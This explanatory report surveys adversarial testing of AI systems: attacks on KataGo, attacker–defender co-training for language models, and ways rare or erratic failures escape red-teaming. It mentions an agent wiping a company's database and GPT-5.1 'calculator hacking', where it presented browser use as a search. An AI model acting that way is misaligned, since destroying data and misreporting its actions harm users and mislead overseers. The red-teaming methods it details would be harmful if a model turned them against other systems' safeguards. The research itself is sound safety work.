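The passing attacker had trained only against KataGo without search. When KataGo used 8 visits a move, the attacker won 15% of its games if its search modeled KataGo as playing straight from its network, and 88% if it also simulated KataGo's search. Giving the attacker more visits did not help when it used the less accurate model of KataGo.

An accurate model of the target mattered. The attacker treated the target as weaker than it was, the opposite of assuming a perfect opponent, and so relied on blunders that a little search prevented. The cyclic attacker sometimes made the same mistake. In some of the games it lost, it could have captured the ring at once but waited because it predicted that KataGo would not defend.

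Accurate predictions were not always enough to win. At 16 visits, the passing attacker won only 8% of its games even when it simulated KataGo's search, because the trick had mostly stopped working. An attacker also did not always need to simulate the whole search. Wang and colleagues examined five positions in which the cyclic attacker had made a mistake that lost a winning game against a target using a million visits a move. Simulating 10 of the target's visits corrected two of the mistakes, 100 visits corrected three, and 100,000 corrected all five.

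### Attacks on hardened networks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 400 games against a new network that used 1,600 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks. It still used a form of the cyclic attack, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits. But its win rate against the old network fell from 97% to 56%.

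Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, training new attackers against a frozen version of each defended program. The first defence was KataGo's continued training on cyclic positions. The second was nine rounds in which a defender trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against the improved defender. The third was a Go program they built with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's can.

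| Target | Attack | Target's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
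| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning when the nine-round defender searched more. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender, and training the ninth attacker took 26%.

The defenders learned to beat the attackers they had met, but not new variations on the same idea. After each round, the improved defender usually beat every earlier attacker if it had at least 16 visits. The next attacker then found a ring of a different size, in a different place, or with a different group inside it. People would find these variations about equally easy to defend against. Searching for attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders.

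The vision transformer result rules out the explanation that the weakness comes from the kind of network KataGo uses. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead. A program that only plays against an equal that judges positions the same way may rarely explore the positions both sides misjudge. If they are right, the Go results support a narrower version of the worry about rational targets. Practice against a highly skilled copy of itself left KataGo unprepared for its own mistakes, and an attacker trained against the frozen network then found them.

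### Attackers that get stuck

In the table's "gift" attack, which is not cyclic, the attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This revives a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead. Tseng and colleagues found the attack by starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. Attackers that started from the fully trained version kept finding cyclic attacks on the same network. But the separately trained attacker in the table started from the same early version and still ended up with a cyclic attack.

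Training can also stall before an attacker finds an existing weakness. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did fairly badly against the defenders they had trained on, which could easily have made those three defenders seem more robust than the rest. But the ninth attacker beat all of them, even when they used a lot of search, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck on mediocre strategies.

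Training against the real target therefore removes the need to assume that the target is rational, but the search can still miss failures because an attacker needs only one reliable way to win. Other methods look for a variety of failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the attack on KataGo with MADRID, which finds situations in which a target fails by using quality-diversity search, a technique that collects many different solutions instead of a single best one.

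A newer Go result is hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined transformer layers with the kind of layers KataGo uses. The original cyclic attacker played the hybrid 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a cyclic pattern. It won 23.9% of these games, compared with 70.4% against a similar network without transformer layers. The hybrid also predicted more accurately which stones in such positions would survive, so it probably does handle them better. But the attacker had learned its strategy against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues did not retrain it against the hybrid. KataGo's hardened networks also looked safe against that attacker until researchers trained it further.

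## What do attackers trained alongside language-model defenders cover, and what do they leave out?

KataGo's defenders learned to beat the attackers they trained against but kept losing to new ones. Several groups now train language models similarly, with an attacker and a defender that adapt to each other. Because the defender keeps improving, the attacker might start to miss mistakes that only weaker or odder targets make, but there is little sign of this so far. A better-documented problem is that attackers converge on a few kinds of attack that work, including against frozen targets.

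### How co-training works

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, give a typical version. An ordinary chatbot often refuses to write attacks, so they first train the attacker on examples. They then alternate between two phases:

1. The attacker stays fixed while the defender learns. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender writes several replies to the new version, and a judge model scores each reply.
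2. The defender stays fixed while the attacker learns. The attacker rewrites a request in several ways, the defender answers each version once, and the judge scores the answers.

Half the requests are harmful and half are harmless. The defender gains points for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, apart from a bonus for following the required format.

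Both phases use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each output with others written for the same prompt. If the rewards in a group have mean m and standard deviation s, an output with reward r<sub>i</sub> has the advantage

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − m) / s

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. It also discourages large changes in a single update and drift from the original model.

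Suppose an attacker writes 16 attacks for one request and gets a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If four succeed, the mean reward m is 0.25 and the standard deviation s is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the attacker learns nothing from the group, which is a problem when the defender rarely fails.

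The formula does not reward variety. Suppose half the attacks in a group use a trick that works 60% of the time and the other half use one that works 40% of the time. The group's mean reward is about 0.5, so attacks using the less successful trick have an average advantage of about (0.4 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.2. Training makes that trick rarer, even though it exposes a real failure.

Liu and colleagues train one model as both attacker and defender, using a related learning rule that compares outputs across a whole batch. Wen and colleagues object that this trains the same weights toward opposing goals. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, trains two separate models, switching between them every ten steps.

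### What the equilibrium guarantee requires

The theoretical case for co-training rests on a theorem by Liu and colleagues that the defender answers every prompt safely at Nash equilibrium. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, a best-responding attacker would send such a prompt, and the defender's payoff would be −1. The defender would do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

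This argument works only if a refusal scores at least 0 on every prompt. In the training runs, a defender that refuses a harmless request gains points because its reply does no harm and loses points because it refused. If harm and refusal carry equal weight, the refusal scores exactly 0. But a harmful reply to the same request also scores 0, because the defender loses points for the harm and gains them for answering, so that reply would count as safe under the theorem. Giving harm more weight than refusal raises the refusal's score above 0 and lowers the harmful reply's score below 0.

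For the guarantee to cover all attacks, the attacker must also be free to send any prompt. In training, however, it has to rewrite a given request while keeping its intent and following a format. Liu and colleagues treat these rules as constraints on the game, so the guarantee covers only attacks that obey them.

"Safe" here means safe according to the judge. Liu and colleagues found that their defenders also improved on tests scored by judges not used in training, so the defenders had not simply learned to score well with one judge. These tests would still miss any blind spot that all the judges share.

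### What random replies allow

The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt. Language models usually sample their replies, and Wen and colleagues point out that the theorem then guarantees only that replies are safe on average.

A made-up example illustrates how much that allows. Suppose there are two prompts. On the hard one, the defender can score 0.2 at best, and it always gives that reply. On the easy one, a safe reply scores 1 and an unsafe reply scores −1. If the defender gives the unsafe reply with probability p, it averages

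(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Suppose the attacker always sends the hard prompt. It would gain by switching to the easy one only if 1 − 2p were below 0.2, that is, if p were above 0.4. The defender gains nothing by fixing its replies to the easy prompt, because this attacker never sends it. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium even if the defender's replies to the easy prompt are unsafe 40% of the time. A tester watching this attacker would see only safe replies.

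If the defender's best score on the hard prompt is v, it can fail on the easy prompt up to (1 − v)/2 of the time. That is 5% when v is 0.9 and 50% when v is 0. The theorem assumes that a refusal scores 0, so v is 0 whenever the defender can do no better than refuse on some prompt.

This gap exists only if some prompts allow a better score than others. In the training runs by Liu and by Wen, a correct reply earns the same maximum whether the right answer is to help or to refuse, so in theory the gap mostly closes. The gap matters more with reward models that also grade the quality of safe replies. Rewarding the attacker only for unsafe replies would also close it, because the attacker would earn nothing from the hard prompt and would switch to the easy one as soon as p rose above 0.

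### A stronger equilibrium, and what training reaches

Wen and colleagues close the gap by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender plays a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They prove that if every prompt has some reply that scores at least 0, then every reply the defender gives with nonzero probability in this equilibrium is safe.

The proof applies to each prompt separately. Let M be the highest score that any reply to the prompt can earn. A defender can average M by always giving a top-scoring reply, so one that sometimes gives a worse reply is not playing a best response. Every reply the defender might give must therefore score M, which is at least 0. On the easy prompt in the example, M is 1, so the defender never gives the unsafe reply.

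Real training falls short of this, partly because a language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives nearly every reply at least a small probability. The defender also gets feedback only on prompts that the attacker sends. If the attacker never sent the easy prompt, the defender could improve on it only through what it learned from other prompts.

Even an ordinary Nash equilibrium can't be reached in practice. Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, so they approximate it by alternating the two phases for a limited number of steps. Alternating best responses may never converge. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each kept switching to whatever beat the other's last move would cycle forever.

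When Liu and colleagues trained defenders alongside attackers, the share of harmless replies during training levelled off near 100%. But their five trained defenders still gave harmful replies to between 21% and 54% of the disguised harmful requests in one outside benchmark, down from between 68% and 99% before training.

Wen and colleagues also saw their attacker and defender stabilise, which they describe as an equilibrium. But five other attack methods still succeeded on 11% to 55% of harmful requests against a trained defender, down from 44% to 75% before training. When a test allowed ten strategies per request, each over several turns of conversation, at least one worked on 85% of requests, down from 95%. Co-training made these defenders considerably safer in most of the tests, but stability between one attacker and one defender is a much weaker result than the equilibrium in the theorems.

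Sometimes the attacker stops winning because it is weak. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The resulting defenders failed on 32% of one benchmark on average, compared with 22% for defenders that had faced a pre-trained attacker, although the results varied a lot between runs.

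### Training against many defenders

In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues co-trained an attacker with a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They found that using many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to probe each defender for its particular weaknesses.

In one run, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. The attacks it found against each defender were then tried on the other eight. Successful attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them. Reusing attacks that worked on one model is therefore a poor substitute for attacking the next model directly. Similarly, attacks on one Go program often failed against another.

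In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of an attacker and its defender throughout co-training and played them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender, including the early, weak ones. This suggests that training against stronger defenders did not make the attacker worse at exploiting weaker ones.

In Go, by contrast, the attacker that relied on passing got worse against an older network as it specialised in beating the newest one. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-Red and its predecessors can try drafts on whichever defender they face before submitting a final attack, so they can adjust to a weak defender even if they have recently practised only against strong ones.

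The result comes from only one kind of task, though, in which the attacker tries to make the defender break its developer's instructions. Earlier versions of the attacker had also trained against the early defenders, so those defenders' mistakes were not entirely new to it. A target from another company might make mistakes that no defender in the training run made.

Success rates also don't show which failures an attacker finds. Wallace and colleagues noticed that simple attacks appeared early in training and more complex ones later. An attacker from late in training could beat an early defender every time with a complex attack and never discover that a simple one would have worked too. That omission could be serious for a developer deciding what to fix, because far more people could carry out the simple attack.

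In agent tasks during training, GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a limited set of files, so its training would never expose a failure that depends on two altered sources. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less training with images, attacks that unfold over several turns, and attempts to get harmful content from the model.

Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a copy of a 2025 public red-teaming competition, while human red-teamers had managed 13%. They caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people may think of new scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider. The competition couldn't test for that, since its organisers had already chosen the scenarios and goals.

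### When attacks become less varied

An attacker trained alongside its defender can still use varied tactics. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of a co-trained attacker's. Training against a changing defender seems to have helped, but both co-trained models also reasoned privately before writing. When Liu and colleagues removed that step, co-training produced the least varied attacks of all.

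Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker, when trained with GRPO, came to rely on a few ways of framing its requests. They tried two remedies to keep its choice of individual words from becoming too predictable. One slightly increased variety but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can vary its wording and still use the same idea every time. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly, or training against a more varied set of defenders.

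The narrowing of attacks may also have affected the defender. On one standard benchmark, Bullwinkel and colleagues' best defender failed 4.7% of the time, the same as a defender from a competing method called AdvGame. On a set of jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, it failed 24% of the time, compared with 10% for AdvGame's. Bullwinkel and colleagues think practice against a narrow range of attacks may explain the gap, but they did not test this by training a defender against more varied attacks.

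Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the narrowing with different models. In each of three runs, the attacker was updated 24 times with GRPO and the defender 12 times with another method. The attacker earned reward only for successful attacks. At intervals, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests it had not trained on. Tava measured the average distance between attacks for the same request, using a model that places similar texts close together, and divided it by the untrained attacker's average. A score of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training.

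The table gives the results at the end of training. The success rates are for the attacker's first attempt at each request, against the original defender.

| Run | Variety (start = 1) | Variety, adjusted for length | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% | 77% |

The variety of attacks fell to about 0.62 of its starting value on average. Part of the drop probably came from attacks getting longer, since longer texts tended to score as more alike even before training. In two of the runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before it fell.

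Tava ended training early, partly for budget reasons, after checkpoints in all three runs had dropped below the chosen threshold of 0.75, which could make the result look somewhat stronger than it is. The experiment also had no frozen defender for comparison, so it can't show whether co-training caused the narrowing. An attacker trained against a frozen chatbot had already settled on the word "invisible" in 2022, and the frozen-defender attacker in Liu and colleagues' comparison narrowed too. The likelier cause is a reward for success but not for novelty, which would mean the attacker's problem is too little exploration, not a mistaken assumption that its target is rational.

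Narrower attacks do not by themselves prove that an attacker misses failures. Tava's untrained attacker wrote more varied attacks, but hardly any of them worked. By the last training update, at least one of the eight attacks succeeded for each of the 26 requests in all three runs.

Tava also automatically sorted the successful training attacks into seven families. Between the first three batches of each run and the last three, successes from the most common early family roughly tripled, from about 290 to about 880. Its share of all successes still fell from 53% to 16%, because the total rose from 541 to 5,616 with the same number of attempts. Four other families also produced many more successes, and the remaining two had been rare from the start.

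Many of those successes may have exposed the same weakness, so their number doesn't show how many different failures the attacker found. To measure that, researchers would need to run the attacker against a target with known failures and track how many it finds as its attacks become less varied.

### Attackers in a released model's safety tests

Companies already rely on trained attackers when they decide whether a model is ready for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes using the GPT-Red approach to both train and test the model. The model resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside material such as web pages, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of attempts to override its developer's instructions.

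These figures are hard to interpret because similar attackers supplied both the training and the test. Results for GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, give some idea of how much worse a model can do against unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that it failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But on scenarios and classes of attack that they had kept out of its training, it failed between 11% and just under 50% of the time.

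Part of that difference arises because the held-out attacks were chosen from ones that had already succeeded against other models. GPT-5.6 did better against attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition, and resisted all of them once a person had corrected one grading mistake. But those people had written their attacks for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacker that had not contributed to training. It also tested the model against attackers that adapt over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training. The model passes that test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors. This is better evidence of robustness than the near-perfect scores against familiar attackers. However, the adaptive attackers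 came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, so they may miss some of the same failures as the attackers used in training.

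## Can erratic behaviour hide a failure even from an attacker that trains on the real target?

Yes, because the attacker still has to observe the target's mistakes, even though it doesn't need a theory of them. If an attack works in only one run out of 1,000, the attacker may drop it before it ever works, get too few successes to learn from, or move on to more reliable attacks. Randomness can also help an attacker, since enough retries will eventually trigger even a rare failure.

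### How consistent models' mistakes are

The bias and variance figures reported earlier come from tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Hägele and colleagues gave these models science and general-knowledge questions, bug reports from real software projects, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. For the coding tasks, they judged consistency by comparing which automated tests each attempt passed.

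Hägele and colleagues found that mistakes tended to be less consistent in longer runs. This could simply reflect difficulty, since hard questions tend to draw both longer reasoning and more errors, so they also compared runs on the same question. On science questions and coding tasks, runs longer than the median for that question were much less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. A tester who tries only short tasks may therefore overestimate how predictable a target is.

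The blog post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that comparison. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case the comparison would reflect the questions rather than the models. This is a fair objection to the claim that long reasoning makes models erratic, but the answers a tester sees vary just as much whatever the cause.

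The results on model size are mixed. Besides testing the Qwen3 models, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was inconsistent. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that in most of the experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper by Hägele and colleagues, replied that two of the three kinds of evidence on size point the other way, and that the link with task length is far more robust. But one of those two is a survey in which people ranked AI models, humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence, which is weak evidence about how language models fail.

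RobertM's other objection, which matters more for testing, is that the study measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost entirely inconsistent even though it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly consistent. A tester therefore can't use the study to learn how rare any particular failure is. The research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for the measure, and reworded its blog post to separate the share of inconsistent errors from the number of errors.

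It may also overstate how erratic the models are. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the 30 samples came from three runs with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the measured variance could be a systematic reaction to the examples.

Combining several answers reduces inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If a system takes the majority of three independent answers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong in the same way, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. Voting does not remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Agents often can't combine attempts this way, because they can't undo an action and try again.

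### Too few runs

If an attack has a probability p of working in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails in all of n runs is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

At a failure rate of p = 0.001 per run, 100 runs have a 90% chance of missing the failure. That chance falls to 5% after about 3/p runs, which is 3,000 here, so a tester who sees no failures in that many runs can rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence.

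| How often the attack works | Chance that 100 runs miss it | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence | Groups of 16 runs with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | 29 | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 | 98.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 29,956 | 99.8% |

These figures are for a single attack. A tester who tries 3,000 different attacks once each can estimate their average success rate, but has a 90% chance of missing any particular attack that works one time in ten.

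Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found that thorough random testing could take longer than training. One of their agents had to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After training for about 300,000 episodes, it fell in about one episode in 110,000. Even a random test as long as training would have had more than a 5% chance of producing no falls. When they compared 50 versions of such an agent by random testing, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36.

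### Too few successes to learn from

A tester who sees the target fail once in 3,000 runs has learned something important, but an attacker in training usually needs many more failures. An attacker trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts if none of them succeeds. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 98.4% of groups of 16 contain no successes, so the attacker can learn from only about one group in 63.

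A lone success counts for a lot because it scores about 3.9 standard deviations above its group's average. But unless the attacker happens to make the attack more reliable, it will need about 1,000 more tries to succeed again.

Poor exploration makes this much worse. If the attacker tries the right attack only once in 100 attempts, and the attack then works once in 1,000, each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and only about one group in 6,250 contains a success. A reader of the training record could not easily tell whether the attacker had rarely tried the attack or the target had rarely failed.

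*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same difficulty in training a model to predict which half-finished replies will end in failure. If failures occur with probability μ, ordinary sampling produces only about one example of failure per 1/μ runs.

Uesato and colleagues worked around the shortage by learning from weaker agents. Earlier versions of an agent fail more often than the finished one, and tend to do so in similar situations, so the researchers used training records to teach a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew many random situations, ran the agent in the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median results for five agents of each kind.

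| Agent | Episodes to a failure, random testing | Episodes to a failure, with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, random testing would have taken about 77 hours to find a fall. The predictor took 70 minutes to train and then found one in about six minutes.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not work if the finished agent failed in ways that earlier versions never did. They also tried replaying the situations in which the agent had failed during training. For one humanoid agent, this found no failures, although the agent could still fall in other situations.

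### Noise that looks like robustness

Research on image classifiers had already shown how randomness can mislead an attacker with full access to its target. Small changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier misidentify it. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Some defences randomly altered the image or the network in every run, so the gradient varied between runs and misled attackers that relied on one run at a time.

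Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over many random versions t of the alteration at each step:

gradient of the average of f(t(x)) = average of the gradients of f(t(x))

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven had seemed robust largely because randomness or something else made their gradients unusable. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

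According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), anyone proposing a random defence now has to check that it doesn't merely hide the gradient. Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs of a hidden gradient, such as random search finding attacks that the gradient method misses. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had come to treat this list as sufficient, even though a defence can pass every check and still appear robust because its gradients are hidden.

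The random search check carries over well to language models. If repeating simple prompts finds failures that a trained attacker misses, the target's good score against that attacker is weak evidence that it is safe. Averaging carries over less well because it can miss rare failures. Six of the seven image classifiers were right at most 9% of the time under the new attacks, so their failures were common once the attacker accounted for the noise. If an attack works only once in 1,000 tries, the average of 16 runs will nearly always be zero.

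### A preference for failures that repeat

An attacker may stop pursuing a rare failure even after seeing it. Suppose one prompt makes the target swear in 60% of runs, and another makes it delete a customer's records in one run out of 1,000. If the attacker gets a reward of 1 for any failure, it averages 0.6 per run from the swearing and 0.001 from the deletion, so training steers it towards the swearing.

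Rewarding severe failures more helps, but the reward for the deletion would have to be over 600 times the reward for the swearing, and even that may not be enough. If the reward for the deletion is 1,000, the attack that seeks it averages a reward of 1 per run and is the better attack. But after 100 tries there is still a 90% chance that it has produced no reward, and the attacker will probably have abandoned it.

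This preference follows from the attacker's goal, so better training would not remove it. Uesato and colleagues note that the quickest way to find a single failure is to keep running the agent in the situation where it is most likely to fail. An attacker that did this perfectly would never test the agent in any other situation.

Estimating an agent's overall risk requires testing a wider spread of situations. The provably best plan samples each situation in proportion to its frequency multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. If two situations are equally common but one is 100 times likelier to produce a failure, that one gets only ten times as many runs. With an imperfect predictor in place of the true probabilities, this plan needed about 15,000 runs to estimate the humanoid's failure rate reliably to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

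### When retries expose a failure

Randomness helps the attacker if retrying is easy. Repeating a request never works on a target that always refuses it, but if the target complies on average once in 1,000 runs, an attacker who repeats the same request has a 63% chance of success within 1,000 tries and a 95% chance within 3,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this with 313 undisguised harmful requests. They first took one reply to each request, choosing the most likely word at every step, and then sampled 10,000 random replies. The table shows how many requests drew at least one reply that a judge model rated harmful.

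| Model | One reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that score the same with one reply per request differ by about ten percentage points with many replies, so testing only one reply can hide differences between models as well as failures.

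With so many replies, even rare errors by the judge also add up. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful reply to about 63% of requests. Olmo's figure would probably have been much higher if the judge had erred that often on its replies, but false alarms may account for part of the increase. The models are also small and much less capable than the strongest of late 2026.

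Some failures that look random depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million with the original wording, but 19% with one of the rewrites. An attacker that varies its wording may therefore find a reliable version of a rare failure much sooner than one that repeats the same prompt, which is a good reason not to dismiss a rare success as a fluke.

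### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers can sometimes estimate the chance of a failure that they have not yet seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. They measure this for a few hundred queries and then extrapolate to the worst query in a much larger set. If p is the probability for the worst query out of n, their method assumes that

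−ln p is multiplied by the same factor each time n grows tenfold

Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour once in 10,000 runs, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 1,000 runs. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.18 and 3.89, so the worst query in 10,000 should produce the behaviour about 0.6% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 2% of the time.

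Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They mostly used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful replies in general, because a developer can read that probability from the model without waiting for the sentence to appear. The forecasts vary with the sample because they use only the ten riskiest test queries. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which is unlikely if an attacker adapts.

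They contrast forecasting with searching for failures directly. A search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss others by looking at the wrong kind of input or getting stuck.

Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of any harmful reply, using importance sampling. They alter the target's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

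estimated risk = average of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the reply's probabilities under the original and unsafe models. A harmful reply that is 100 times more likely under the unsafe model counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that can recognise the failure.

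Other methods don't need an unsafe version of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but regularly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the failure.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the target's replies. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that draw the most extreme behaviour, generates more prompts like them, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, the prompts left after three rounds represent the most extreme one in 1,000 of the original distribution. With as few as 200 queries, the method could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote excessively long replies. It works because length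 comes in degrees, so each round can select prompts that bring the replies closer to the failure. It would work less well for a failure that either happens or doesn't. The tests also used settings that made the target answer a given prompt the same way every time, so the estimates concern rare prompts and not erratic replies.

### Failures without an attacker

Some failures happen in ordinary use, without an attacker. Hägele and colleagues cite a *Fortune* report from July 2025 that Replit's coding agent wiped out a software company's database and then apologised for a "catastrophic failure". One such incident can't show whether the agent would do the same again in the same situation.

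OpenAI has documented a less dramatic case in more detail, which it calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Training an attacker to extract secrets or harmful instructions would not teach it to look for this behaviour.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) look for such problems before release by taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. When they applied this method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the audit found calculator hacking.

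For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI also tests some types of misbehaviour with prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. On those types, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. Difficult prompts can reveal what a model does under pressure, but they seem to be a poor guide to how often it fails in ordinary use.

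The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated and real environments. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a tester would need about 8,500 ordinary conversations at the real rate, compared with about 176,000 at the predicted rate.

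Even a very large simulation can miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of never producing it.

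## How should a test be designed when the target may be erratic?

A tester rarely knows in advance whether a target's worst failures are systematic or erratic, or whether a given attacker would look for them, so a test should use several kinds of attacker, repeat runs, and reserve some runs for ordinary use. The tester can try the same attackers on models with known failures to see how much the attackers miss. Nobody seems to have tested the following procedure as a whole, but there is some evidence or argument for each step.

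### A procedure

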